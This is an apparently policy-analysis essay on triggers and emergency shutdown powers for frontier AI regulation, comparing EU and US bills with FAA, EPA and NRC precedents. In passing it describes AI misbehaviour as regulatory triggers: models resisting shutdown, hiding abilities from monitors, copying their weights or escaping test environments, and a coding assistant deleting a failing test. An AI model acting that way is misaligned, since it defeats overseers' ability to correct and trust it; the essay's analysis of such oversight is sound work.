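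A small change in RAISE's wording can delay incident reports. In the original text, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarizes, a developer had 72 hours to report from the time it knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that wants more time can keep investigating. IRMI notes that the report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so in this case the developer owes the state reasons.

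The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. The threshold lets developers plan ahead, and officials can still correct a model's classification when it is wrong.

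### Four kinds of trigger

Computing power is the easiest trigger for a developer to check. A common approximation multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer would know before training that the EU's duties would apply and that SB 53 wouldn't. But the European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that neither marks the point where models become dangerous.

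A fixed number also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. Limits based on cost have the same problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. That sum leaves out earlier experiments, but it was far below California's threshold, and changing the threshold would have taken another bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York had the same $100 million condition before it adopted California's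 later definition. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a limit on training doesn't count that computation.

Tests of capability fit the danger better because they measure what the model can do. But a developer learns whether its model crosses the threshold only after paying for training. The developer can also test badly, for instance by giving the model poor instructions or too little time, and then report that the model could not do the task. Agencies have to replace tests as models improve, and even a good test covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

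A trigger based on incidents can cover harms that nobody listed, because drafters can describe the failure of control and leave the consequences open. The original RAISE text counted unauthorized access to a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, as an incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. SB 53 is narrower because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore qualify only under another heading, such as the one for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. A company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report, and the first one anyone notices may be a catastrophe.

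The size of the harm is the most stable trigger, since 50 deaths will matter as much in ten years as they do now. It is perfectly clear after the harm occurs, but applying it beforehand requires a forecast, and the official's two advisers disagreed by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above the usual threshold, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the phrase "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer could read either standard carefully and still not know whether it covered its model. Laws that count only the harm from one incident also miss a model that helps criminals carry out thirty attacks that kill five people each.

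| Trigger | Clarity | Stability | Ease of evasion | Fit with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High, even before training | Low, because methods improve | Moderate: shift computation from training to use | Poor: it measures effort, not ability |
| Tested capabilities | High after training, if the agency publishes the test | Moderate, because tests wear out | Moderate: test weakly | Good for listed harms only |
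| Observed incidents | Moderate: people can dispute what counts | High | Easy for a company that doesn't monitor | Good, even for unlisted harms, but perhaps too late |
| Size of harm | High afterwards, low beforehand | High | Hard, except by disputing the forecast | Close, but it doesn't identify the models |

Drafters can combine the triggers, using each where it fits best. Computing power can determine who has to run tests, since testing is a light enough duty that some errors are tolerable. Poor test results or an incident can then justify restricting a model, and the size of the harm can guide the choice of tests. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 has some of this structure. According to Quartz (2026), it names four risks and would apply to models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The size condition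 spares start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Drafters still have to decide how exact a trigger should be. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour settles in advance what drivers may do, while a standard against driving at an "excessive speed" leaves a court to settle it later. The rule takes more work to write because someone has to work out the right number, but it saves drivers, lawyers and judges from having to interpret "excessive" in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to take less work overall when the same question comes up often.

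Suppose an agency could spend $10 million writing a rule with an exact test for attacks on power grids, or $1 million writing a standard against "unacceptable cyber risk". Applying the rule costs $100,000 per model, while applying the standard costs $1 million per model in expert reports and legal fees. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $900,000 per model, so it breaks even after ten models.

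The rule applies to releases, so its value depends on how often companies release models rather than how often catastrophes occur. If five companies each release four models a year, the test breaks even in six months, after ten releases. It won't break even if models improve so quickly that the agency has to replace the test after four months, when it has been used on only six or seven models. Exact rules therefore suit dangers that recur and that testers already understand, while a standard is a better use of money for the many scenarios that may never arise.

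When New York's legislature first passed RAISE in 2025, the bill set a standard barring large developers from releasing any model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final version, modeled on California's law, omits this standard. Such a ban is especially weak against catastrophic risk because courts would decide much of what it means only after the harm. Until then, a cautious developer might withhold a safe model, while a reckless one might release a dangerous model and prepare to defend the release in court.

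Kaplow observed that precedents can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule. An AI agency will decide few cases, so it should publish its reasons in each one, including when it allows a release.

### Rules about who decides, on what evidence and when

Lawmakers who can't foresee the right decision can still specify who will make it, what evidence that person needs and how long she has. After the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country had no clear answer about who should decide or what evidence should trigger a decision. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but officials hadn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it didn't help companies outside the process.

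The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would supply much of this procedure. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them or deploying them after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but they could deploy without them if the government missed its deadline.

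That default protects companies from an agency that never answers, but how well it protects the public depends on staffing. If five companies each submitted a new or substantially changed model every two months, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do a year. A team that takes 30 days per review can do 12 a year, so the NSA would need three teams, or five if every review took the full 60 days. With fewer teams, it would have to let some models through unexamined or rush its recommendations.

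An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put more pressure on developers. Its testing program would be mandatory above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki forbids deployment unless the developer complies and sets fines of at least $1 million a day.

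Congress has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer could begin production after 90 days if the EPA did nothing, which risked letting dangerous chemicals through. Since 2016 the agency has had to make a finding on each chemical first, which risks holding up safe ones, and it has missed the 90-day deadline for most chemicals. For AI, lawmakers could choose the default according to whether the release is reversible. If the NSA misses its deadline, a company could offer the model on its own servers but would need a decision from the agency before publishing the weights. The agency should also have to announce that it missed the deadline and explain why. Otherwise the public might mistake its silence for a finding that the model is safe.

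Procedural rules can't replace the other kinds. A company that knows it will get an answer within 60 days can plan its launch, but it still doesn't know what to change in the model.

### Granting powers early and using them late

Winter and Bullock think governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know what the rules should be. In the strategy they call radical optionality, a government avoids heavy regulation for now and spends freely on building the ability to regulate well later. They doubt that officials can predict technology. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. But they reject waiting until the danger is obvious, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers take years. A government that starts late may overreact because it knows too little.

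Most of the powers they would grant now concern information, and they support incident reports, audits, government testing and whistleblower protection. The burden can be small. By their count, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. They also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs.

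Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, given the stakes. This resembles the expected-value reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The argument is easier to accept here because taxpayers bear most of the cost and no company loses its product because of a forecast.

They would also let agencies define "frontier model", since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. But an agency could also quickly change the definition to cover a company it dislikes. A legislature could limit this by allowing only one update a year, requiring six months' notice, and applying each update only to models whose training begins afterwards. The definition would then lag behind the technology by a year or so, which is probably tolerable if it only determines who must run tests.

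The main objection is that officials who have a power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, so they don't propose wider emergency powers. They point to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which, as they see it, the government appeared to punish the company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Similar powers could be useful if a model really were out of control.

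Their answer is oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. The White House is a weak safeguard against abuse by the executive branch, as their own example suggests. Information powers also carry some risk, because an official who knows which company failed a test can put private pressure on it. But she can do far less damage with a test report than with a standing power to shut models down.

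A legislature that wants a shutdown power ready can write the trigger into the statute and give the agency no authority until the trigger occurs. Officials would find it harder to threaten a company with such a power than with one they could use at any time. But this does little to protect companies if the trigger is so vague that officials can claim it has occurred whenever they like.

### A trigger that a developer could apply

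"Serious and immediate danger" is that vague. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* advises regulators to specify an extreme risk first and then use scenarios to imagine how it could arise. For "serious", drafters could adopt the usual legal threshold and list the abilities most likely to cause harm on that scale. For "immediate", they could ask whether outsiders will be able to use the model within 30 days. In the case of power grids, the result might read:

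> A developer must notify the agency within 72 hours, and must not release the model for 30 days after that, if:
>
> 1. a version it plans to release within 30 days succeeds in at least 10 of its first 200 attempts at the agency's published grid test, with only the safeguards that users cannot remove switched on; or
> 2. any version, without instructions from an authorized person, enters a computer system it has no permission to use, copies its own weights elsewhere or disables the developer's monitoring.

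The threshold of ten successes allows for luck. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time in the long run has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching ten in 200 attempts, while one that succeeds 10 percent of the time almost always will. At 5 percent, the odds are about even. The rule counts only the first 200 attempts because a developer whose model succeeds 5 percent of the time could otherwise repeat the test until the model scored below ten. With three runs of the test, the developer would have about an 84 percent chance of getting such a score at least once.

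The company in the earlier example can now work out for itself whether it may release its model. Its engineers counted 6 successes with the safeguards on, and the outside evaluator counted 40 with them off. If the company keeps the model on its servers, the safeguards stay on, so the 6 successes count and the release can go ahead. If it publishes the weights, the 40 count and it must wait. It could have learned this months before the launch and changed its plans. A model with 9 successes is hardly safer than one with 10, but a rule that people can apply without asking an official has to be somewhat arbitrary at the margin.

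The second condition covers a model that leaves its test environment and connects to another company's server, even if it does nothing there and scores zero on every grid test. Neither condition covers a model that can persuade thousands of people to empty their accounts at the same bank on the same morning. Nobody thought to write a test for this ability, though the damage might exceed $1 billion.

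The statute could keep a narrow power to act on a danger it does not list. The head of the agency would have to sign the order, publish an explanation of why the expected harm is as large as the listed ones, and begin writing a test for the danger within 30 days. The company that receives the order would have had notice of this procedure but not of the particular danger. Later developers would be able to read the test before they release a model.

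## What other safety laws require when an agency acts before a hearing

Suppose the model passes the grid test and the company releases it, keeping it on its own servers. Three weeks later, two power companies find intruders in their control systems. Both companies' logs contain an unusual sequence of commands that the model also used in testing. The official wants the model offline tonight, but a hearing would take ten days. American agencies that regulate food, mines, reactors, pesticides and aircraft have faced the same choice, some for more than a century. US law lets them act first in an emergency if the owner can challenge the decision afterwards.

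### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

On October 2, 1906, Chicago food inspectors ordered a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food at once. When the company refused, the inspectors stopped all business at its warehouse, which typically held about $2 million worth of goods. The company's lawyers argued that frozen poultry would keep until a hearing, and that nobody could prove it had been wholesome after the inspectors destroyed it.

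In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let the city destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing. The inspectors' opinion didn't bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards. They would lose unless a jury found that the food had been unfit to eat, so they acted at their own risk, much as Captain Little did when he seized the Danish ship. Justice Peckham also wrote that closing the whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The ruling supports an official who stops one dangerous model, but not an official who blocks a company's other products to make it cooperate.

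A lawsuit afterwards is worth less today because federal law bars most damages claims over an agency's policy judgments. An AI company that won its hearing would get its model back but probably not the money it had lost, which makes an early hearing more important. The company has one advantage over the owner of the poultry, since an agency can stop a model without destroying it. Engineers can later run the same version to find out whether the official was right, so the official should order the company to keep the weights and logs.

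### Weighing a hearing against the danger

Modern courts use three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. Judges consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much less likely it would be with extra procedure, and how much that procedure would burden the public. Eldridge lost because the agency relied largely on doctors' written reports, he could reply in writing beforehand, and he would receive back pay if he won a later hearing.

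A company must show that the law protects its interest before a court will weigh its claim. Mark and Scher think due process poses little threat to AI licensing, but they advise regulators to define a developer's "entitlement" and specify when it begins. A company with paying customers has a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission to release a model, so it matters that this model is already on sale.

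Suppose a suspension costs the company and its customers $30 million a day, which nobody will repay. One in five such orders would prove mistaken at a full ten-day hearing, perhaps because human criminals had copied the commands from a manual. A one-day hearing by video would catch half of these mistakes. The disaster would cost $100 billion, the danger is the same every day, and a suspension removes it completely. If the official acts at once, the expected cost of mistaken suspension is

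1/5 × 10 days × $30 million = $60 million.

If the regulator holds a hearing first, the public is exposed to the danger in the meantime. The table shows the sum of the expected loss from mistaken suspensions and the expected loss from a disaster during the wait.

| Chance that the model causes the disaster within ten days | Suspend now, full hearing within ten days | One-day hearing first | Full hearing first |
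|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $60 million | $28 million | $10 million |
| 0.2% | $60 million | $47 million | $200 million |
| 1% | $60 million | $127 million | $1 billion |

The example shows that only the danger during the wait can justify skipping a hearing, although judges don't do this arithmetic and an official would rarely know the numbers. The possibility that a model might cause a disaster next year doesn't justify refusing the company a hearing this week. The one-day hearing is never the worst choice in the table, which makes it attractive to an official whose advisers disagree. It becomes a bad choice if the worried adviser has good evidence that the disaster could happen tonight.

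The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to coal mines in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A federal statute required inspectors to stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The government had to answer an operator's request for temporary relief within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court found the statute's criteria specific enough to guide inspectors, and accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes, as in any regulatory program. Publishing specific criteria for intervening against AI models would likewise make it easier for an agency to defend acting before a hearing.

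### Nuclear orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend a license before a hearing. Its regulation, *§ 2.202 Orders* on eCFR, requires the order to describe the violation or hazardous conditions, state what the NRC proposes to do, and tell the recipient of its right to demand a hearing. The order normally takes effect later, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if public health or safety requires this or the violation was willful. The NRC must state its reasons for doing so.

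The recipient then normally has 20 days to demand a hearing on whether the order is right. Separately, it can ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect because the NRC had no adequate evidence, only "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC described this second right in almost the same words in an order against a Mr. Nottingham. The NRC's staff must answer a request to lift immediate effect within five days.

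NRC (2015) clarified that the recipient of an order must first produce some evidence that the order is unsound, but the staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports it. This division would suit AI regulation because the developer holds most of the logs and can produce them quickly, while the agency would still have to defend its own decision.

When the NRC first proposed the separate challenge, it described an accelerated hearing as a "proper balance" between private and governmental interests. The regulation still favors the government. The presiding officer can't pause the order while considering the request, and the recipient can't use subpoenas to get the staff's documents. If the presiding officer upholds the immediate effect, that decision is final within the agency. If she rules for the recipient, the original order stays in effect until the commissioners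 issue their own, so a company could win its challenge and still be closed. That may be tolerable for a reactor, whose operator accepted these rules along with its license. An AI statute could instead let a ruling for the developer take effect after 48 hours unless the agency head overruled it in writing.

A nuclear order can start with an unverified allegation. In October 1986, NRC staff suspended the license of a company that serviced radiotherapy machines after investigating allegations about its work. An AI official who receives a whistleblower's complaint should also investigate what she can before acting, because an unchecked complaint would be hard to distinguish from mere suspicion.

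### The herbicide order of 2024

Farmers used the herbicide DCPA on crops such as onions and broccoli. In 2013, the EPA told the manufacturer, AMVAC, to study DCPA's effects on the thyroid, and AMVAC submitted the main study in 2022. It showed hormone changes in rat fetuses at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, although a dose ten times as high did not harm their mothers' thyroids. The EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams. Such hormone changes can impair a child's brain development, and doctors would be unlikely to trace the damage to a pesticide years later.

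In August 2024, the EPA suspended every pesticide containing DCPA (Federal Register, 2024), which it called its first such emergency action in almost 40 years (EPA, 2024). The agency had to find both an "imminent hazard" and an "emergency". An imminent hazard exists if serious harm is substantially likely during the time needed to cancel a pesticide's registration, which the EPA put at 18 months or more. An emergency exists if the harm is substantially likely even during a hearing on temporary suspension, which one court expected to take three or four months. The test is therefore whether serious harm is substantially likely before the procedure the agency wants to skip would end. An AI statute could use the same test, which would give officials a more definite question than whether a model is "dangerous".

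AMVAC proposed milder measures. It had stopped selling DCPA and offered to limit its use to California and Arizona, require a 200-foot buffer between spraying and neighboring land, and cap how much each worker handled in a day. The EPA agreed that the buffer would protect neighbors. With the daily cap, the safety margin for workers applying the herbicide rose to 98, just below the EPA's target of 100. But the EPA found that nobody could reliably track how much each worker mixed, loaded and sprayed. It also had no way to enforce the company's promise to stop sales, and farmers still had DCPA in storage.

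An AI company might similarly promise to block dangerous requests or pause its model. The official should accept the promise if she can verify it, because a verifiable promise would often be better for everyone than an order. If she can't verify it, she should explain why.

The EPA also considered who would lose from the suspension. According to Mondaq's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, farmers and food processors challenged the agency's previous emergency suspension in court in 1986. The DCPA order cites that case for the need for a "rough and ready balancing" of health risks against economic benefits. The EPA found that DCPA was very useful to growers of bok choy and kale, who had few alternatives, and much less useful to growers of dry onions. An AI official should likewise identify which customers have no substitute for the suspended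 model.

AMVAC could demand a hearing that would start within five days. After the evidence was presented, a judge would have ten days to recommend a decision, and the head of the EPA would then have seven days to make one. Staff who argued the agency's case couldn't discuss it privately with those deciding it. AMVAC could also go straight to a federal court. The suspension would lapse unless the EPA began the process of cancelling the registrations within 90 days.

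AMVAC could still have asked why the EPA had no time for a hearing when the agency had received the study two years earlier. The EPA could answer that it had spent much of those two years analyzing the results and negotiating, and that pregnant women were still being exposed. A long-standing danger can be an emergency, but the EPA was partly responsible for the shortage of time. An official who spends months discussing an AI model's flaws with its developer should schedule a hearing during that time.

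### When the agency has to ask a court

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has less power to act before a hearing than the EPA or the NRC. It can order a recall itself only after a hearing, so if a product poses an imminent risk of death or severe injury, the Commission has to ask a federal court to act. In 1987, it sued the makers of all-terrain vehicles under this power, and they agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models.

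A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if a sworn statement shows that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The judge must record why the order couldn't wait, and the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

After the two intrusions, the official could probably reach a judge that evening. The company would then get an independent decision before it lost anything. This would delay the agency by a few hours, which may be too long if a model is already copying itself. A judge who sees technical logs at midnight, and hears only the agency's explanation of them, may also approve almost any request. The main benefit may be that the official has to put her case in writing and swear to it.

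### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act without a court. On March 13, 2019, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with a two-page order in the Federal Register, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The order begins with the statutes that let the agency act immediately in an emergency, then describes two crashes within five months, one in Indonesia that killed 189 people and one in Ethiopia that killed 157.

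When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, found that wreckage from Ethiopia and better satellite data showed some similarities between the flights, which raised "the possibility of a shared cause". He didn't claim to know why the aircraft had crashed, but his finding gave airlines a specific claim to dispute. He also explained what had changed that day. The public particularly needed to know this because, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the FAA had been reaffirming the aircraft's safety while regulators from dozens of countries grounded it.

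Elwell limited the order by letting aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing and letting airlines get permits to fly without passengers to a storage or repair base. An AI official could similarly give a hospital a few hours to move to another service, and let engineers keep running the model on an isolated machine to look for the fault. Anyone with a substantial interest in the FAA's order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

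The order is a good model for reasons an official must write in a hurry, but it has two gaps. Elwell didn't explain why milder measures, such as extra pilot training, wouldn't be enough. He also set no date for reviewing the grounding, which would last until the FAA decided it was no longer necessary.

The FAA ended the grounding after 20 months with *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), in which it noted that the law requires it to begin a proceeding immediately after an emergency order. It found that the two crashes had a common cause, but it didn't propose permanent requirements for repairs until August 2020. The long wait doesn't show that the grounding was wrong, since the aircraft needed a new design. But airlines couldn't learn from the 2019 order when the FAA would next have to defend the grounding.

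### When the emergency measure is a rule

The official may want to bind every developer at once, for example by requiring all of them to block the commands the intruders used. The usual process of proposing a rule and inviting comments is slow, and the final rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review can take up to 90 days before the comment period and another 90 after it. With 30 to 60 days for comments, the process could take 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting time.

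To use the "good cause" exception that Vermeule discusses, an agency must find notice and comment "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. It must also publish a brief statement of its reasons. Agencies often use the exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards.

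The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2012), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had published about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) identified 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 that agencies hadn't proposed first. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them, or 71 percent.

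The 82 rules are only about 7 percent of the 1,177 major rules agencies issued in those 12 years. The two reports counted different kinds of rules, so comparing them doesn't show whether agencies now skip notice less often than they did before 2010.

Half of the 82 rules responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without proposing them first. This is some evidence against the fear that an exception used in a crisis will spread to ordinary government. It doesn't refute Vermeule's claim that judges relax their scrutiny in emergencies, because GAO didn't assess whether agencies were right to claim good cause.

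Some judges have been strict about good cause. Mark and Scher cite the D.C. Circuit's view that courts should accept it "only reluctantly", and a district court's ruling against the federal mask mandate on public transportation. But the D.C. Circuit also accepted a good-cause claim for a 2003 rule about pilots' licenses that agencies adopted in response to the September 11 attacks. An AI agency can't be sure that a court will accept its claim, so it should explain in each case what would happen during the months that ordinary rulemaking takes.

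Agencies now almost always ask for comments afterwards. They did so for 99 percent of the interim rules in GAO's later review, compared with 63 percent of the major rules without prior notice in the earlier one. According to GAO, agencies in the earlier period frequently amended or finalized rules in response to comments. But GAO concluded in 2012 that agencies could do more to respond, and it recommended guidance. It kept that recommendation even though the White House budget office doubted that guidance would help much. A company that has to obey a rule before it can comment gains little from commenting if the agency doesn't answer. An emergency rule for AI should therefore include a date by which the agency will reply.

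### The minimum contents of an emergency order

These laws differ in who decides and how quickly a hearing follows, but together they suggest six things that an emergency order should contain. The table compares the FAA's order with one that the official could issue after the two intrusions.

| Content | The 737 MAX order | An order against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The FAA's statutory power to act at once in an emergency | The emergency clause of the AI statute, with a finding that its conditions are present |
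| Facts relied on | Two crashes, new wreckage evidence and better satellite data | Two intrusions, with the same commands in both sets of logs and in the company's test records |
| Why delay is dangerous | New evidence that the crashes might share a cause, while the aircraft were still flying | Other operators have the same flaw and need 30 days to repair it, and a hearing would take ten |
| Scope | Two versions of one aircraft, with exceptions for landing and repairs | One version of one model, with exceptions for engineers and a few hours' grace for hospitals |
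| Route of challenge | A federal appeals court, within 60 days | A request to lift the order, with a decision within five days, and then a court |
| Date of review | None | 14 days after the order |

An official could write this on one page in an hour, especially if she had kept an evidence file. The EPA's experience with DCPA suggests she should add a sentence on whether milder measures would be enough. For example, cutting off the model's internet access might not be enough if customers could copy its commands and run them themselves.

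The order should also name an official the company can call, as the FAA's did. If the company can show within an hour that the agency misread a log, neither side should have to wait five days to correct the mistake. Statutes that give agencies such powers over AI models differ in how many of these elements they require. Some of the evidence may also be too dangerous to publish.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

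The FAA had an accident record to work from. Fatal crashes of new airliners are rare, investigators know how to determine causes from wreckage, and the two aircraft were nearly identical. An AI official has no comparable record of intrusions. Two unrelated intrusions would both contain the suspicious commands 4 percent of the time if one in five ordinary attackers uses them, and 25 percent of the time if half do. Perhaps nobody has collected the figures she would need to know how common the commands are.

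The EPA had a settled test. It had asked for a particular kind of study, and it compared the results with a target that AMVAC knew. Testers of AI models don't yet agree on methods. For instance, the company's engineers and the outside evaluator got very different results when the same model attacked a simulated power grid. The official therefore has to explain why her test should be trusted, which makes it harder to keep her order as short as it needs to be.

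Reactors and pesticides also need a license before anyone may use them. The agency already has a file on each one, the owner knows the license conditions, and some judges regularly hear such disputes. Most AI developers have no license that an agency could suspend, and few judges have examined a model's logs.

An AI agency should sometimes act before a hearing. In the worked example, suspending the model at once was still the best choice when the chance of disaster within ten days was 1 percent. But the evidence is weaker for AI than for aircraft, which makes mistakes more likely and an early hearing more valuable. Legislators who give an AI agency the FAA's power to act first should also require a hearing within five days of a request, as pesticide law does.

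## Emergency shutdown powers in AI laws and bills

Whether the official can take the model offline after the two intrusions depends on where she works. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, she would have to rely on older laws, because by December 1, 2026 neither Congress nor California had enacted any of the shutdown powers proposed that year.

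The American proposals differ in how much an official would have to explain. One would let the government act as soon as it determined that a listed incident had happened. Another would require the official to make a written finding and defend it at a hearing. A third would require the official to go to a judge before acting.

### The law in force and the proposals

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Articles 90 to 93, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

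Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on July 23, 2026. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before this Congress ends on January 3.

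The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Instead, Trahan began reworking the bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without him. They disagree about how far the bill should override state laws, among other things. If the bill doesn't pass by January 3, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

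Three other American proposals are at an earlier stage:

- **The SAFE AI Act.** Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on November 19, while the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text. It promises due process and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The drafters still have to turn that phrase into a usable trigger.
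- **California's recommendations.** A state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this alongside mandatory safety standards and independent testing. The legislature would have to pass a law first. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with it on one, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.
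- **The AEGIS Act.** Under this draft, which Anthropic wrote and showed to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to obtain a court order. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

China can draw on its general Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, which covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public security. The law imposes a duty of proportionality. Officials must match their measures to the likely harm and, if several measures would work, prefer one that protects people's rights and does less damage. But the law has no trigger written for AI models, so developers can learn little from it about when officials might stop a model.

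### What the government must show

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order once he "determines that a covered incident has occurred". An incident counts if, outside structured testing, a model does one of four things:

1. It resists a lawful instruction to shut down.
2. It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
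3. It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend.
4. It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the third requires any harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and someone could probably find such a case most weeks. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could therefore usually find an incident to cite. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who decides and which actions the Secretary can order, so Frazier's criticism is strongest about when the power applies.

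The same trigger is too narrow for some serious dangers, because the Secretary can't act on a forecast. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that gave testers accurate help with a nerve agent. Nothing has happened outside testing, so the Secretary has no power to stop the release, even though it could not be undone.

The attack on Hugging Face, which happened shortly before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, might not qualify either. It began in an OpenAI evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Government lawyers could argue that the exclusion for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) stopped applying once the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured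 testing", which it doesn't define. Excluding tests makes sense, because otherwise a company that tested its models thoroughly would create incidents for the government to act on. The drafters could keep this protection and still cover the attack by excluding only what a model does inside the test environment.

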